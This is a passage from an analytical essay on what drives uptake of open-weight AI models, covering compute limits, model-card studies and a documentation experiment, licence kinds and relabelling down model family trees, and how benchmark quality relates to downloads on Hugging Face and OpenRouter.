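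With language models, the best evidence that cost matters comes from comparing downloads with hosted use. People who supply their own machines mostly download models under 10 billion parameters. On OpenRouter, where the host supplies the machines, very large models such as DeepSeek's and MiMo-V2-Flash have taken much of the traffic, even though small models are available there at lower prices. If people simply preferred small language models, we would expect them to choose small ones there too, although the two groups of users differ and developers who pay to use OpenRouter may have harder tasks.

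The download gap between small and large language models therefore probably reflects both limits on computing and automated traffic, with the limits on computing accounting for a good part of it. Hugging Face's ratio of about four, for leading models of each size, includes automated traffic, so the difference in the number of people who download them could be smaller. In the Mozilla survey, 27% of developers named infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge, more than named any other problem.

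## Does better documentation bring more users?

Someone whose computer has enough memory to run a model still has to find the model, judge whether it suits the job and get it working. A publisher can help with all three by describing the model well, which takes about an hour of writing and no computing. If documentation brings in users, it may be the easiest way to spread a release.

### What a good model card holds

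On the Hub, this description goes in the model card. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), asking developers to publish one or two pages with every trained model. The nine sections cover the model's details (maker, version, licence), intended use, factors that may affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations and caveats. Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to report results separately for different groups of people, because a face-detection model can do well on average and still fail on darker-skinned women.

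"Model Cards for Model Reporting" recommends that cards name the uses a model doesn't suit, such as very short texts. A good card can therefore reduce downloads by turning away people whose needs the model wouldn't have met. So downloads can show whether a card attracts users, but not whether it is good.

Hugging Face's model card template includes a section on how to get started, usually a few lines of code that load the model and run it on an example. The labels at the top of the card matter too, because people can use them to filter the Hub's list of models by task.

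Most model cards contain little information. Laufer and colleagues found a median length of 238 words. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) found that 74.3% of the 32,111 cards on the Hub in October 2022 mentioned training, but only 17.4% discussed limitations and 15.4% gave an evaluation. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) covered 97,940 models that other people visibly reuse. Software that inventories each model's parts could fill in only 19.5% of the model-card fields on average. The software may miss facts that publishers put in ordinary sentences, but the result still suggests that people reuse many poorly documented models.

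### How popular models' cards differ

Popular models tend to have better cards. In Liang and colleagues' data, the cards of the 100 most-downloaded models averaged 521 words, compared with 191 for all cards. In *What do we know about Hugging Face?* (2024), Jones and colleagues compared the top 1,000 and bottom 1,000 of 15,000 widely used models. They had GPT-4 check each card for five parts (a description, limitations, instructions, training and evaluation) and combined the result with a count of the details the publisher had filled in. The top models scored significantly higher. The pattern is less clear in small samples. In *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (2026), the correlation between a model's download rank and its card's similarity to a draft template ranged from −0.04 to 0.33, and one of the samples had only 16 models.

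Wu and colleagues did the most detailed comparison. They sorted their 66,909 models by downloads over 30 days, labelled the top 10% popular and the bottom 80% unpopular, and left out the 10% in between to keep the groups distinct. They then compared 31 features of each model, including the length of its card, the number of code examples, the size of its files and whether it had a licence label. They repeated the analysis using likes instead of downloads.

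The median model card had 451 words in the popular group and 234 in the unpopular group. The unpopular group's median was close to the Hub-wide median. Ranking by likes gave a similar gap, 483 words against 240. Popular models' cards also had more code examples and more links to GitHub and to research papers.

For downloads, 28 of the 31 features differed significantly between the groups, but in a sample of 60,000 models even trivial differences pass a significance test. Wu and colleagues therefore also measured the size of the differences. Only 13 features reached the usual threshold for a small effect, and none reached the threshold for a medium one.

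The largest difference was in card length, with a Cliff's delta of 0.296. This means that in a random pair of one popular and one unpopular model, the popular one has the longer card about 65% of the time, counting ties as half. A delta of 0 would mean that neither group tends to have longer cards, and 1 would mean that every popular model's card is longer than every unpopular one's.

### Predicting popularity from the whole page

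Wu and colleagues also tested how well the features together predict popularity. They dropped five that overlapped heavily with others and trained a random forest on the remaining 26. A random forest scores each model by combining the results of many decision trees. Each tree sorts models by a series of questions, such as whether the card has more than 300 words.

The forest's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.861 for downloads and 0.848 for likes. AUC is the probability that the forest scores a randomly chosen popular model higher than a randomly chosen unpopular one, so guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking would give 1. Card length alone would reach about 0.65, converted from its Cliff's delta, which measures the same thing as AUC on a different scale.

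The forest is worse at picking out popular models than you might expect from its AUC of 0.861. If 111 of 1,000 models were popular, the same proportion as in this study, the forest would label about 80 models popular at the rates Wu and colleagues report. It would be right about 49 of them and miss the other 62 popular models. The task was also easier than in real life, because the study excluded borderline models.

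They used permutation importance to find out which features the forest relied on. They shuffled one feature's values at a time among the test models, so that each model got another model's card length, for example, and measured how far the AUC fell. The table gives the results for downloads.

| Feature | Pairs in which the popular model has more | Fall in AUC after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the card | 65% | 0.035 |
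| Total size of the files | 43–57% | 0.027 |
| Links to GitHub | 63% | 0.024 |
| Words in the label block | 58% | 0.022 |
| Links to research papers | 63% | 0.019 |
| Code blocks | 64% | 0.013 |

Card length ranked first, but the forest's performance fell by only 0.035 without it. That probably understates the role of documentation as a whole, since long cards usually also have links and code, which the forest could still use. Model size, by contrast, barely differs between the groups but helps the forest when combined with other features.

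The forest did much worse on types of model it hadn't been trained on. When Wu and colleagues trained it on one type of task, such as image models, and tested it on another, the AUC fell by an average of 0.149 for downloads and 0.123 for likes. When they trained it on one type of publisher and tested it on another, the AUC fell by 0.171 for downloads and 0.162 for likes. For language models, the AUC fell from 0.861 to 0.664. Training on all the other groups at once raised the AUC by only 0.03 to 0.05.

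We might expect the random forest to transfer better between groups if long model cards attracted users in the same way everywhere. But some loss is inevitable because groups write cards of different lengths. A 400-word card may be long for a hobbyist and short for a company, so a length cut-off that works for one fails for the other.

### What else could explain the pattern

Wu and colleagues say their results don't show that documentation causes popularity. Fame could explain the link instead, because a well-known company has a large audience for anything it releases and staff to write the card. In the journal version of the study, *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI*, Liang and colleagues found that organisations' cards were more complete than individuals' at every level of downloads. Wu and colleagues' forest also worked well on company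 models alone, with an AUC of 0.881, so the pattern isn't just a difference between companies and hobbyists. But companies range from Google to unknown start-ups, and no feature in the study records how well known a publisher is.

Another possible explanation is that better models get both more users and better cards. None of the 31 features measures how well a model performs, and the closest one records only whether the publisher entered any test results. Links to research papers have a similar problem. A model with a linked paper usually comes from a team that did enough work to publish one, and adding a link to a weak model wouldn't improve the model.

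A model may also attract users before it is well documented. Publishers keep editing cards after release, as users ask questions and point out mistakes. Castaño, Cabañas and colleagues (2024), in *How do Machine Learning Models Change?*, studied more than 200,000 saved changes to over 50,000 models and found that new releases of a model often included large updates to its documentation. *When Models Meet Users* (2026), which summarises this research, notes that edits to documentation and settings become more common relative to changes to the weights later in a model's life. Wu and colleagues read every card on one day in February 2026, when the models were at least six months old, so some of the 451-word cards may have had 100 words when the first users found them.

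The Hub keeps past versions of each model card, so researchers could compare the card on release day with downloads several months later. This would show whether the documentation came before the downloads, but it wouldn't isolate the effect of documentation, because famous developers with strong models would still write longer cards on release day.

Wu and colleagues recorded whether a model was compressed, but not whether it was a fine-tune of another model. Part of the gap between 451 and 234 words may also exist because derivatives such as fine-tunes usually have few users and shorter cards than original models.

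The sample excludes models with fewer than two likes, and documentation might help those models most. The study therefore can't show whether a better model card would have brought them their first users.

A long model card can still be wrong, and word counts don't separate careful cards from exaggerated ones. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites research that found a significant gap between the performance developers claim and what other people get when they run the model.

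### Adding cards to 42 models

According to Jones and colleagues' review, developers say in surveys that documentation affects which model they choose. But the only way to be confident of an effect is to change some model cards and see whether use of those models changes. Liang and colleagues did this in November 2022, when the Hub had about 75,000 models, a fortieth of today's number.

The researchers chose 42 models that were among the 5,000 most downloaded, dated from 2021 or 2022, and had either no model card or one of at most 100 words. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote a new card for each model. The new cards averaged 597 words and took about 40 minutes each to write. The team uploaded 26 cards in the week of 7 November and 16 the following week, then compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after. As a control group, they randomly selected 92 similar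 models and left their cards unchanged.

They analysed the results with a difference-in-differences method, which subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the models that got cards:

effect = (treated after − treated before) − (comparison after − comparison before).

The subtraction removes any rise in downloads that all models share in a given month. Before subtracting, Liang and colleagues divided each model's downloads by its own earlier average so that one very popular model wouldn't dominate the results.

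The results differed greatly between the two batches. Downloads of the 16 models in the later batch rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while downloads of the comparison group didn't change significantly. Downloads of the 26 models in the earlier batch rose by 2.2%, slightly less than the comparison group's 2.4%, so the cards had no visible effect on this larger batch. The average rise across all 42 models was about 12%, without subtracting any change in the comparison group.

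Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday hid the effect in the earlier batch. This explanation is weak because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads. The comparison models also went through the holiday, and their downloads rose.

It seems more likely that something other than the cards affected the later batch. With only 16 models, two or three that happened to become popular could account for much of the 29% average increase, although the journal version used a robust regression, which gives extreme values less weight. Automated traffic also makes an effect this large harder to believe. If programs made four in five of the downloads and nobody changed those programs, the remaining downloads would have had to rise by 145% to raise the total by 29%. Three weeks is also a short time for people to find a new card, try the model and add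 it to their software.

Liang and colleagues don't report randomly choosing which models got cards, so the two groups may have differed in ways the filters didn't catch. All 42 models were already popular without a proper card, so a model can spread without one, but the study doesn't show what a card would do for an unknown release.

Liang and colleagues describe the result inconsistently. The preprint's abstract reports a moderate correlation, but its introduction treats the cards as the cause of a moderate increase. The journal version leaves the experiment out of its abstract and moves it to the supplementary figures, where the caption still reports a "moderate effect". The journal version also discloses that two of the researchers worked for Hugging Face, which encourages publishers to write cards. It would be fairer to call the result inconclusive. Even if the 29% figure is right, it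 is small compared with the several-hundredfold differences in downloads between some releases.

### Later experiments on neighbouring questions

Liang and colleagues called for larger randomised studies, but nobody seems to have published one on model cards since. The closest later experiments concern other software.

Shen and Sood (2026), in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, tested whether visible popularity attracts users. In 2023 they took 622 new Python packages, gave extra GitHub stars to 100 randomly chosen ones, and bought 50 more stars for 25 of those. Downloads over the following months were no different from those of the other packages. They then used a script to download 4,814 randomly chosen packages 100 times each and compared them with 19,102 others. The inflated download counts led to no detectable rise in later downloads.

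They think developers may ignore stars and look at documentation and maintenance instead, because choosing bad software wastes their time. That is plausible, but the experiments varied only stars and download counts. The experiments could also have missed a moderate effect. Downloads vary so much between packages that, even with nearly 24,000 packages, the second experiment could reliably detect a change in average downloads only if it was larger than about 83%. An effect like the 29% in Liang and colleagues' later batch would have gone undetected.

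Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, varied the descriptions of two tools, but the readers choosing between them were AI agents. Adding praise with no factual content, such as calling a tool world-class, raised the share of agents that picked it by about 43 percentage points. A checkable specification worked no better than a single superlative. Removing the praise and listing each tool's limits in labelled fields raised the rate at which the smaller of the two models tested picked the tool that could do the job from 49% to 88%.

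If agents choose models the way they choose tools, wording could affect uptake far more than it does with human readers, and boastful model cards would do well. This is only a possibility, because the experiment covered tools, not models, and its main results come from two small OpenAI models. The experiment does show that a description can attract users without helping them choose well.

### What a proper test would look like

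A proper test would start with at least several hundred models that have a sparse model card or none. Few of the top models would qualify, since *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) found cards for 993 of the 1,000 models it selected as the best. Researchers would ask publishers for permission, group similar models by task, size and past downloads, and randomly choose which models in each group get a new card. Random assignment would account for fame and capability, because strong models from famous developers would be about equally common with and without new cards. Researchers should randomize by publisher rather than by model, because a publisher who liked the new card might copy it to models meant to go without.

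The number of models needed on each side is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s ÷ d)²,

where d is the smallest effect worth detecting, s is the standard deviation of the change in downloads across models, and the two constants give the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Working backwards from Liang and colleagues' confidence intervals, s was about 10 percentage points in the earlier batch and 38 in the later one. To detect a 5% rise, a study would need about 60 models on each side if s is 10, and about 900 if it is 38. Writing 900 cards at 40 minutes each would take 600 hours. A language model could draft them much faster, but someone would have to check that it hadn't invented training data or test results.

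Testing several kinds of model card would show which part brings users. Some models could get only the labels that the Hub uses for search, some only a working code example, and some a full card. If the labels brought as many users as the full card, documentation would be helping people find models rather than judge them.

Researchers should count distinct users instead of raw downloads, and follow them for at least six months to see whether they stay or build anything. They should also check whether the new users came from similar models in the comparison group. If a model card only moves people from one model to another, the gap between the groups overstates its effect, and a publisher would gain nothing once every rival had a good card.

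Hugging Face is in the best position to run this experiment, since it has the user records and controls the upload page. It could prompt a random half of new publishers to complete their model cards, then compare how many users each half's models attract. It would include the models of publishers who ignored the prompt, because those who follow it are probably more diligent.

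## Do licences and access conditions change who builds on a model?

Someone who has found a model and has enough memory to run it may still lack permission to use it. The model card names the licence, which sets the terms for using, changing and sharing the files. Some publishers also require people to fill in a form before downloading. If these conditions affect which models people choose, models with few conditions should spread further than similar models with many.

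### Kinds of licence

A model without a licence isn't free for everyone to use, because copyright normally leaves the rights with the author, who gives others permission through a licence. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorted the licences of 605,367 models on the Hugging Face Hub in April 2025, about 37% of the models there. The table merges some of its smaller groups.

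| Kind | Examples | Main condition | Share of these models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | Apache 2.0, MIT | Keep the licence text and credit the author | 62.8% |
| AI-specific | OpenRAIL, Llama, Gemma | Avoid listed uses or meet a company's terms, and pass the terms on | 19.0% |
| Non-commercial | CC BY-NC | No commercial use | 3.1% |
| Copyleft | GPL-3.0, CC BY-SA | Share changed versions under the same or compatible terms | 1.2% |
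| Public domain | CC0 | None | 0.4% |
| Unclear | Unrecognised labels | Varies | 13.5% |

There are two sorts of AI-specific licence. Use-restricted licences such as OpenRAIL generally allow commercial use but ban certain purposes, such as surveillance or generating misinformation. Company-specific licences are written by a developer for its own models. Meta's licence for Llama 3 allows most commercial use, but a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out must ask Meta for a separate licence. Anyone who distributes a derivative must begin its name with "Llama 3" and pass on the licence. Google also required anyone distributing a derivative of its earlier Gemma models to pass on its terms, which banned uses such as sexual chatbots.

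Gating requires users to share at least a username and email address before they download a model, and the publisher may also require further details and agreement to specific terms. On the Hub, a gate protects only one repository, so if somebody uploads a compressed copy of a gated model without a gate, anyone can download the copy. A gate also blocks software that doesn't have the access key of an approved account, so it may reduce automated downloads as well as deterring people.

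### What people download

In Longpre and colleagues' hand-labelled sample of popular models, 55.1% of 2025 downloads went to models under open-use licences, which set few or no limits on use. Models with no documented licence received 31.2%, those with an acceptable use policy (a list of banned uses) received 9.7%, and those whose main condition was attribution received 3.0%. Gated models accounted for about 3.6% of downloads.

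The same paper gives conflicting accounts of the trend. According to the caption of its licence chart, open-use licences are being replaced mainly by licences with acceptable use policies. But in its main table, the share of downloads under such policies fell from 14.5% in 2023 to 9.7% in 2024 and stayed there in 2025, while the open-use share was 54.1% in 2023 and 55.1% in 2025. Excluding models with no documented licence, the open-use share rose from about 77% to 80% between 2023 and 2025.

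The caption may describe a longer period. Use-restricted licences were rare before 2022, when Stable Diffusion came out under one, so their share has grown since 2020. But the table is the better guide for recent years, and it doesn't show use-restricted licences displacing open ones. Instead, it shows growth in the shares of models with attribution terms and models with no documented licence.

The 31.2% is probably the most informative figure here, because it suggests that many people download popular models without checking whether they have permission. Some of these models may have a clear licence elsewhere, as when an unlabelled compressed copy comes from a licensed base model. But missing licences are also common beyond the Hub's most popular files. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, traced 12,180 GitHub projects to the 3,988 models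 they load and 708 datasets behind those models. Across the projects, models and datasets, 35.4% declared no licence. Of the models with no declared licence, 902 came from individuals and 339 from companies.

### Licences get looser down the family tree

Laufer and colleagues compared the licences of parent and child models across 320,065 links in the Hub's family trees. The licence changed in about 15% of them, or roughly 48,000. As with tasks, they looked for the ranking of licences that fits the most changes, and the best ranking fitted 84% of them. Gemma and Llama licences are near the start of this ranking, and Apache 2.0 is closer to the end. When a child of a Gemma-licensed model changed licence, it most often switched to Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which has Gemma's list of banned uses.

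Laufer and colleagues conclude that pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal action. This may be part of the explanation, but the ranking doesn't simply run from strict to loose. GPL-3.0, which requires people to share their changes on the same terms, comes after MIT, which doesn't. Some of the new labels may also come from carelessness, since training libraries often write the model card. A person who uploads an adapter may also mean the label to cover only that small file.

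Whatever the cause of the relabelling, a developer who finds a Gemma derivative marked "Apache 2.0" has no obvious reason to think that Google's terms still apply.

Jewitt and colleagues traced licence terms from models into the software that uses them. They searched GitHub for Python files that name any of 9,112 models with more than 20 likes, checked that the code loads the model, and compared the model's licence with the project's. The two licences conflicted in 35.5% of 362,424 links. Only 0.4% of projects using a model with an AI-specific licence kept that kind of licence, compared with 25.3% for copyleft models and 91.9% for permissive ones.

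The 35.5% conflict rate depends heavily on Jewitt and colleagues' assumption that an application must include the terms of any AI-specific licence on a model it uses. Permissively licensed projects that use such a model make up 109,214 of the 128,568 conflicts. Without them, the rate would be about 5%. The European Commission's compatibility table, which doesn't cover these licences, flags 3.2%.

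The rule is also debatable. Most of these projects probably contain only a line of code naming the model, and each user's computer downloads the weights from the Hub. It isn't obvious that a programmer who shares only the code has to pass on Meta's terms, or that putting the code under MIT breaks them. So the study is good evidence that developers rarely pass on licence terms with their software, but the 35.5% is probably far above the true rate of breach.

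Permissive licences have conditions too, and publishers often make them hard to meet. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, checked 4,077 models with a permissive label and found that 95.8% lacked the full licence text. Only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of the GitHub applications. When a model had both, 5.75% of the applications that used it kept the notice, although an application that only fetches a model by name may not have to keep it.

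The small search model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 also lacks the licence text, yet it is the Hub's most downloaded model, and 907 applications in the study depend on it.

Wang and colleagues report conflicts in 52% of the chains from software to model to dataset. They use an even stricter rule, which counts even MIT and Apache 2.0 as incompatible in some combinations. They reported 60 of the conflicts to developers, who had confirmed 11 and fixed 8 when the study came out. Two models with conflicts had more than 107 million and 5 million downloads, so a model can be widely used despite a licensing problem.

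### Do permissive terms bring more users?

Permissive licences can explain at most part of the shift that Lambert and Brand tracked in which models people build on, from Mistral to Llama to Qwen. Mistral published its leading models under Apache 2.0, as Alibaba does with most recent Qwen models, but Meta released Llama under its own, more restrictive licence and gated access to it. Looser terms may have helped Qwen overtake Llama, but they can't explain why Llama had overtaken Mistral.

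Llama's success doesn't show that licence restrictions are harmless, because the clause that attracted the most attention affects very few companies. It applies only to those with more than 700 million monthly users. For a student, a start-up or an ordinary company, the Llama 3 licence allows almost everything that Apache 2.0 allows, with some extra duties about names and notices. A developer could therefore read the terms carefully and still choose Llama.

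A permissive licence isn't enough to get people to build on a model. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence in January 2025, yet its very large models still have few derivatives.

The image generator FLUX.1-dev, which has the most children of any model in Laufer and colleagues' data, allows a more direct test. On the same day in August 2024, Black Forest Labs released FLUX.1-dev under a non-commercial licence with gated access and a sibling, FLUX.1-schnell, under Apache 2.0. The two models are the same size and have almost the same design, and FLUX.1-dev attracted more derivatives despite its stricter terms. The comparison isn't perfect, because schnell was built to produce an image in very few steps, which reduces quality somewhat and makes it harder to fine-tune. But people evidently cared more about starting from a better model than about having a more permissive licence. Many of them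 were presumably hobbyists making adapters for artistic styles, who had little reason to care about commercial rights.

In a study of popular and unpopular models, Wu and colleagues found only a negligible link between popularity and whether a model's page declared a licence. Declaring a licence ranked ninth among the most useful features for predicting likes and outside the top ten for predicting downloads. This feature doesn't distinguish an MIT licence from a non-commercial one, so the result doesn't show whether permissive terms help. The study also aimed to exclude gated repositories, so it can't measure the effect of gating.

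Developers say that licences matter. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 people who publish models on the Hub and 95 who use them in software on GitHub. Of those who rated the licence as a factor in choosing a model, 48.8% of publishers and 34.7% of users called it critical. Among users, only model size and documentation scored higher. But when asked for their three main worries about reusing a model, 23.2% of users and 14.0% of publishers included breaking a licence. More users, 42.1%, included models that perform worse than claimed.

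These answers are easier to reconcile with the download data if people treat the licence as a pass-or-fail test. A company might rule out every non-commercial model at the start, then choose among the rest by size and quality. The licence would then matter a great deal, but its effect would be hard to see among popular models because most of them pass. Some of the gap surely also arises because people don't always do what they say, and only a small fraction of the people Ajibode and colleagues invited took part.

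### When a developer changes its licence

The clearest evidence would come from a model whose licence terms changed while everything else stayed the same. Google's Gemma comes close. The Decoder reported that earlier versions had Google's own restrictive licence and that Gemma 4, released in spring 2026, was the first under Apache 2.0.

Google's *Gemma 4* (2026), which announced the change, reports that people had downloaded Gemma models more than 400 million times since the first release in February 2024 and made over 100,000 variants. That is about 16 million downloads a month. By 9 June 2026, Gemma 4 alone had passed 150 million downloads, according to the Google blog post *See what 3 builders are making with Gemma 4* (Eisinger, 2026). That is at least 45 million a month, nearly three times the earlier average.

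The licence doesn't explain all of this increase, and may not explain much of it. Gemma 4 was also Google's most capable open model family, with four sizes for hardware from phones to workstations. The earlier average is a poor baseline because it includes a period when the Hub had far less traffic, so Gemma's monthly rate just before the change was probably well above 16 million. It would be fairer to compare Gemma 4's first ten weeks with Gemma 3's, and both with those of another company's models released at the same times.

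A licence may also affect commercial use more than downloads, because people can download a model to try it under almost any terms but need permission to sell a product built on it. A rise in Gemma's share of new derivatives, or in its use by companies, would therefore be better evidence that the licence mattered. Lambert and Brand's published shares end before Gemma 4 came out, and Google's figure of 100,000 variants is its own count, which uses a different method from Hugging Face's.

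Nathan Lambert, who leads the same tracking project, expects any effect to be slow. *Gemma 4 and what makes an open model succeed*, an article in his newsletter Interconnects, argues that adoption takes a long time after a release and that technical staff across the industry have become comfortable with Qwen. If so, few people may switch in the first few months after a licence change, even if it removes an obstacle.

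Changes to the licence of an existing model would give a cleaner test, because the weights stay the same. In January 2024, about a month after releasing the small language model Phi-2, Microsoft changed its licence from research-only to MIT. A researcher could use the weekly download histories that Longpre and colleagues published to compare Phi-2 before and after the change with similar models whose terms didn't change. The recent launch would still complicate the result, because downloads often change between a model's first and second months for other reasons. Counting commercial products built on the model would be more useful than counting downloads, but much harder.

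Alibaba published most sizes of Qwen2.5 under Apache 2.0 but the 3-billion-parameter version under a research licence that bars commercial use. If licences matter much to people who build on models, that version should have fewer derivatives than we would expect from the numbers for the next smaller and larger models.

### Whom the terms stop

Licences probably have the most effect on organisations that have something to lose and are easy to find. Large companies usually have lawyers check the terms of outside software before it goes into a product, and courts do enforce such terms. Jewitt and colleagues' follow-up cites a 2024 ruling in which a French appeal court ordered the telecoms company Orange to pay substantial damages for breaking a copyleft software licence. It also cites legal scholars who think that many restrictions in AI companies' terms of use are fragile, so a court might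 treat a list of banned uses differently from a duty to share code.

Hosting companies are even easier to find than companies that use a model internally, because they advertise the models they sell. A clause like the one in Kimi K3's licence, which requires larger hosts to reach an agreement with Moonshot, is therefore fairly easy to enforce. Terms can also exclude customers by location. The Llama 3.2 licence didn't give people living in the European Union, or companies based there, rights to the versions that handle images, although Europeans could still use products that other companies had built with them. A European company that followed the terms had to choose another model for work with images.

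Some organisations face limits that aren't in any licence. Willison quotes Lambert's view that people greatly underestimate how many companies can't use Qwen or DeepSeek because the models come from China. These include companies that would run the models on their own machines and know the weights can't send data back to the developer. They worry about hidden flaws in code the model writes, which outsiders can't rule out without the training data. Government programmes may set similar rules. South Korea dropped Naver Cloud from its programme for home-grown AI for using parts of Qwen, not for breaking Alibaba's licence. These organisations can't use a Chinese model even under Apache 2.0, so a less permissive American or European model may be their only choice.

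Public data contains almost no record of companies rejecting models because of their licences. If a bank's lawyers reject a model, the Hugging Face Hub records nothing, or perhaps one download by the engineer who tested it. Download counts therefore tend to understate how much licences matter to companies, and counts of derivatives probably understate it further because many derivatives come from hobbyists.

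Individuals seem to worry less about licences. They publish many models without one, and their derivatives of Llama or Gemma often carry looser terms than the original. Many may not know what the terms require. Wang and colleagues sampled discussions about licences from model pages on the Hub and found that 21.1% were questions about what a licence allows, compared with 3.6% on GitHub. Half of the Hub discussions were still open when the study ended. A hobbyist who gets no answer can carry on anyway, because a developer almost certainly won't sue over a fine-tune with a few dozen downloads.

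People who want to use a model for fraud or harassment have even less reason to obey its licence. An access gate could in principle do more, since it collects applicants' details and lets the publisher refuse them, but a single approved person can leak the weights. In February 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for access. Within about a week, someone had posted the weights on a public file-sharing network, where anyone could download them without giving a name or accepting any terms.

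## How much do quality, tool support and habit matter?

Among the models they can run and are allowed to use, companies choose partly on quality. But some strong models have had few downloads and some weaker ones a great many, so other things must matter too, such as whether people's existing software can load a model and what they already know how to use.

### Small leads in quality, large leads in use

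Lambert and Brand compare uptake with two measures of quality. The first comes from Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Arena turns the votes into Elo scores, a rating system borrowed from chess. If one model scores d points more than another, voters should prefer it with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A 20-point lead therefore means winning about 53% of the votes, and a 50-point lead about 57%. The second measure is the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs standard tests on models and combines the results into one number.

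The best Chinese open-weight model overtook the best American one on both measures in late 2024 and stayed ahead by a fairly small margin. The lead in downloads became much larger, with Chinese models gaining about 1.05 billion in the year to March 2026 and American models about 546 million. Lambert and Brand explain this by saying that people who use open models choose the best one by default, so a small lead in performance can produce a large lead in use. If everybody with the same task picks the top model, a model that is 1% better could in principle get all of those users.

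The benchmarks and the download counts mostly cover different models. The benchmarks compare each country's single best model, which is usually very large. DeepSeek V3, which put China ahead on Arena in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters. Qwen accounts for 942 million of the 1.15 billion Chinese downloads, and much of that comes from small Qwen models. Those small models may also be the best of their size, but comparing only each country's top model can't show whether they are.

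Quality and use match more closely on OpenRouter, where the host supplies the hardware and customers can pick a model of any size. Meta had 37.4% of open-model tokens there in January 2025, but by August no Llama model made the monthly top ten. Meta had released Llama 4 in April, a launch that Interconnects calls a fiasco. Llama 4 probably wasn't the only cause of the decline. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 had just come out when Meta's share peaked, and they would have taken customers from Llama even if Llama 4 had been somewhat better.

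OpenRouter customers can switch models by changing a name in their code, so a model developer that falls behind can lose them within months. Installed software keeps downloading that developer's older models for much longer.

Lambert seems to take a different view of quality. In his newsletter in April 2026, he predicted that the success of Google's Gemma 4 would depend entirely on ease of use, and that a 5–10% swing on benchmarks wouldn't matter at all. The two views are compatible if quality works mainly as a threshold, where a model has to be among the best of its size before people consider it, and other factors then determine whether they adopt it.

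A few recent releases fit this idea. In September 2026, Interconnects listed three models that scored between 45 and 49 on the Intelligence Index: GLM-5.3, GLM-5.3-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. They had between 410,000 and 761,000 downloads one to two and a half weeks after release. K2-Horizon-375B scored 37.8 and had 1,200 downloads, and IBM's Granite-4.2-30B scored 16.5 and had 9,800. Of the top three, the highest-scoring model had the fewest downloads, though it was also the newest. Five models are too few to settle the matter, especially since Z.ai and Alibaba, which made the top three, already had large followings.

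### Similar models with very different uptake

Lambert and Brand's RAM scores compare a model's downloads with the tenth-highest count for its size and age. This makes it easier to find cases that quality and size don't explain. The table gives the scores 60 days after release.

| Model | Parameters | RAM, day 60 | Downloads by day 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100–250 billion | 13.68 | 6.5 million |
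| Nemotron Super 120B | 100–250 billion | 10.96 | 5.2 million |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 100–250 billion | 6.71 | 3.2 million |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 100–250 billion | 0.68 | 323,000 |
| GLM-5 | Over 250 billion | 9.07 | 6.6 million |
| Kimi K2.5 | Over 250 billion | 7.66 | 5.6 million |
| Qwen3.5 397B | Over 250 billion | 5.74 | 4.2 million |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Over 250 billion | 1.00 | 732,000 |
| GLM 4.7 | Over 250 billion | 0.67 | 491,000 |
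| DeepSeek V3.2 | Over 250 billion | 0.46 | 339,000 |

GPT-OSS 120B, from OpenAI, is the clearest success. It scored 19.19 after a week and 20.31 after 180 days. Chinese models led both benchmarks throughout those months, so it wasn't the strongest open model available. DeepSeek V3.2 stayed below 1 at every age Lambert and Brand report, up to day 90, even though an earlier DeepSeek model had given China that lead.

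RAM exaggerates the gap between GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek V3.2. At day 90, GPT-OSS scored about 37 times as high but had only 16 times as many downloads. The difference arises because the tenth-place model in DeepSeek's size class, the largest, had about 1.1 million downloads at that age, compared with roughly 475,000 in GPT-OSS's class, the next one down. GPT-OSS faced weaker competition, and the next most downloaded model in its class was Mixtral 8x22B, from 2024.

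Lambert and Brand take the scores as a sign that American models remain popular. The two leaders in the 100–250 billion parameter class are American, and some companies won't use Chinese models at all. But Qwen3.5 122B also did well in that class, and three Chinese models in the largest class scored above 5, so country of origin can be only part of the explanation.

Comparing two models from one developer removes the effect of the developer's country and reputation. Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking and Kimi K2.5 a few months apart, each with about a trillion parameters, yet K2.5 had nearly eight times as many downloads by day 60. Z.ai's GLM-5 had 13 times as many as its earlier GLM 4.7. The newer models may have been better. Traffic on the Hub was also growing, but only about sixfold in a year, which is too slow to explain an eightfold or thirteenfold rise within a few months.

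GLM-5 also benefited from a convenient format. A version compressed to eight bits per weight has 7.9 million downloads in Lambert and Brand's list of the most-downloaded models in May 2026, close to the total for all official versions of GLM-5 at day 90.

A low RAM score doesn't always mean few users, because it leaves out hosted use. Tencent's Hy4 preview, a 770-billion-parameter model released on 28 August 2026, scored 0.06 after a week. By mid-September, according to Interconnects, OpenRouter customers were running 1.9 trillion tokens a day through it. GLM-5.3-Flash handled slightly fewer, 1.8 trillion, but its RAM score was 4.94, about 80 times as high. DeepSeek V3.2 may have had many hosted users too.

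### What has to happen before people can run a new model

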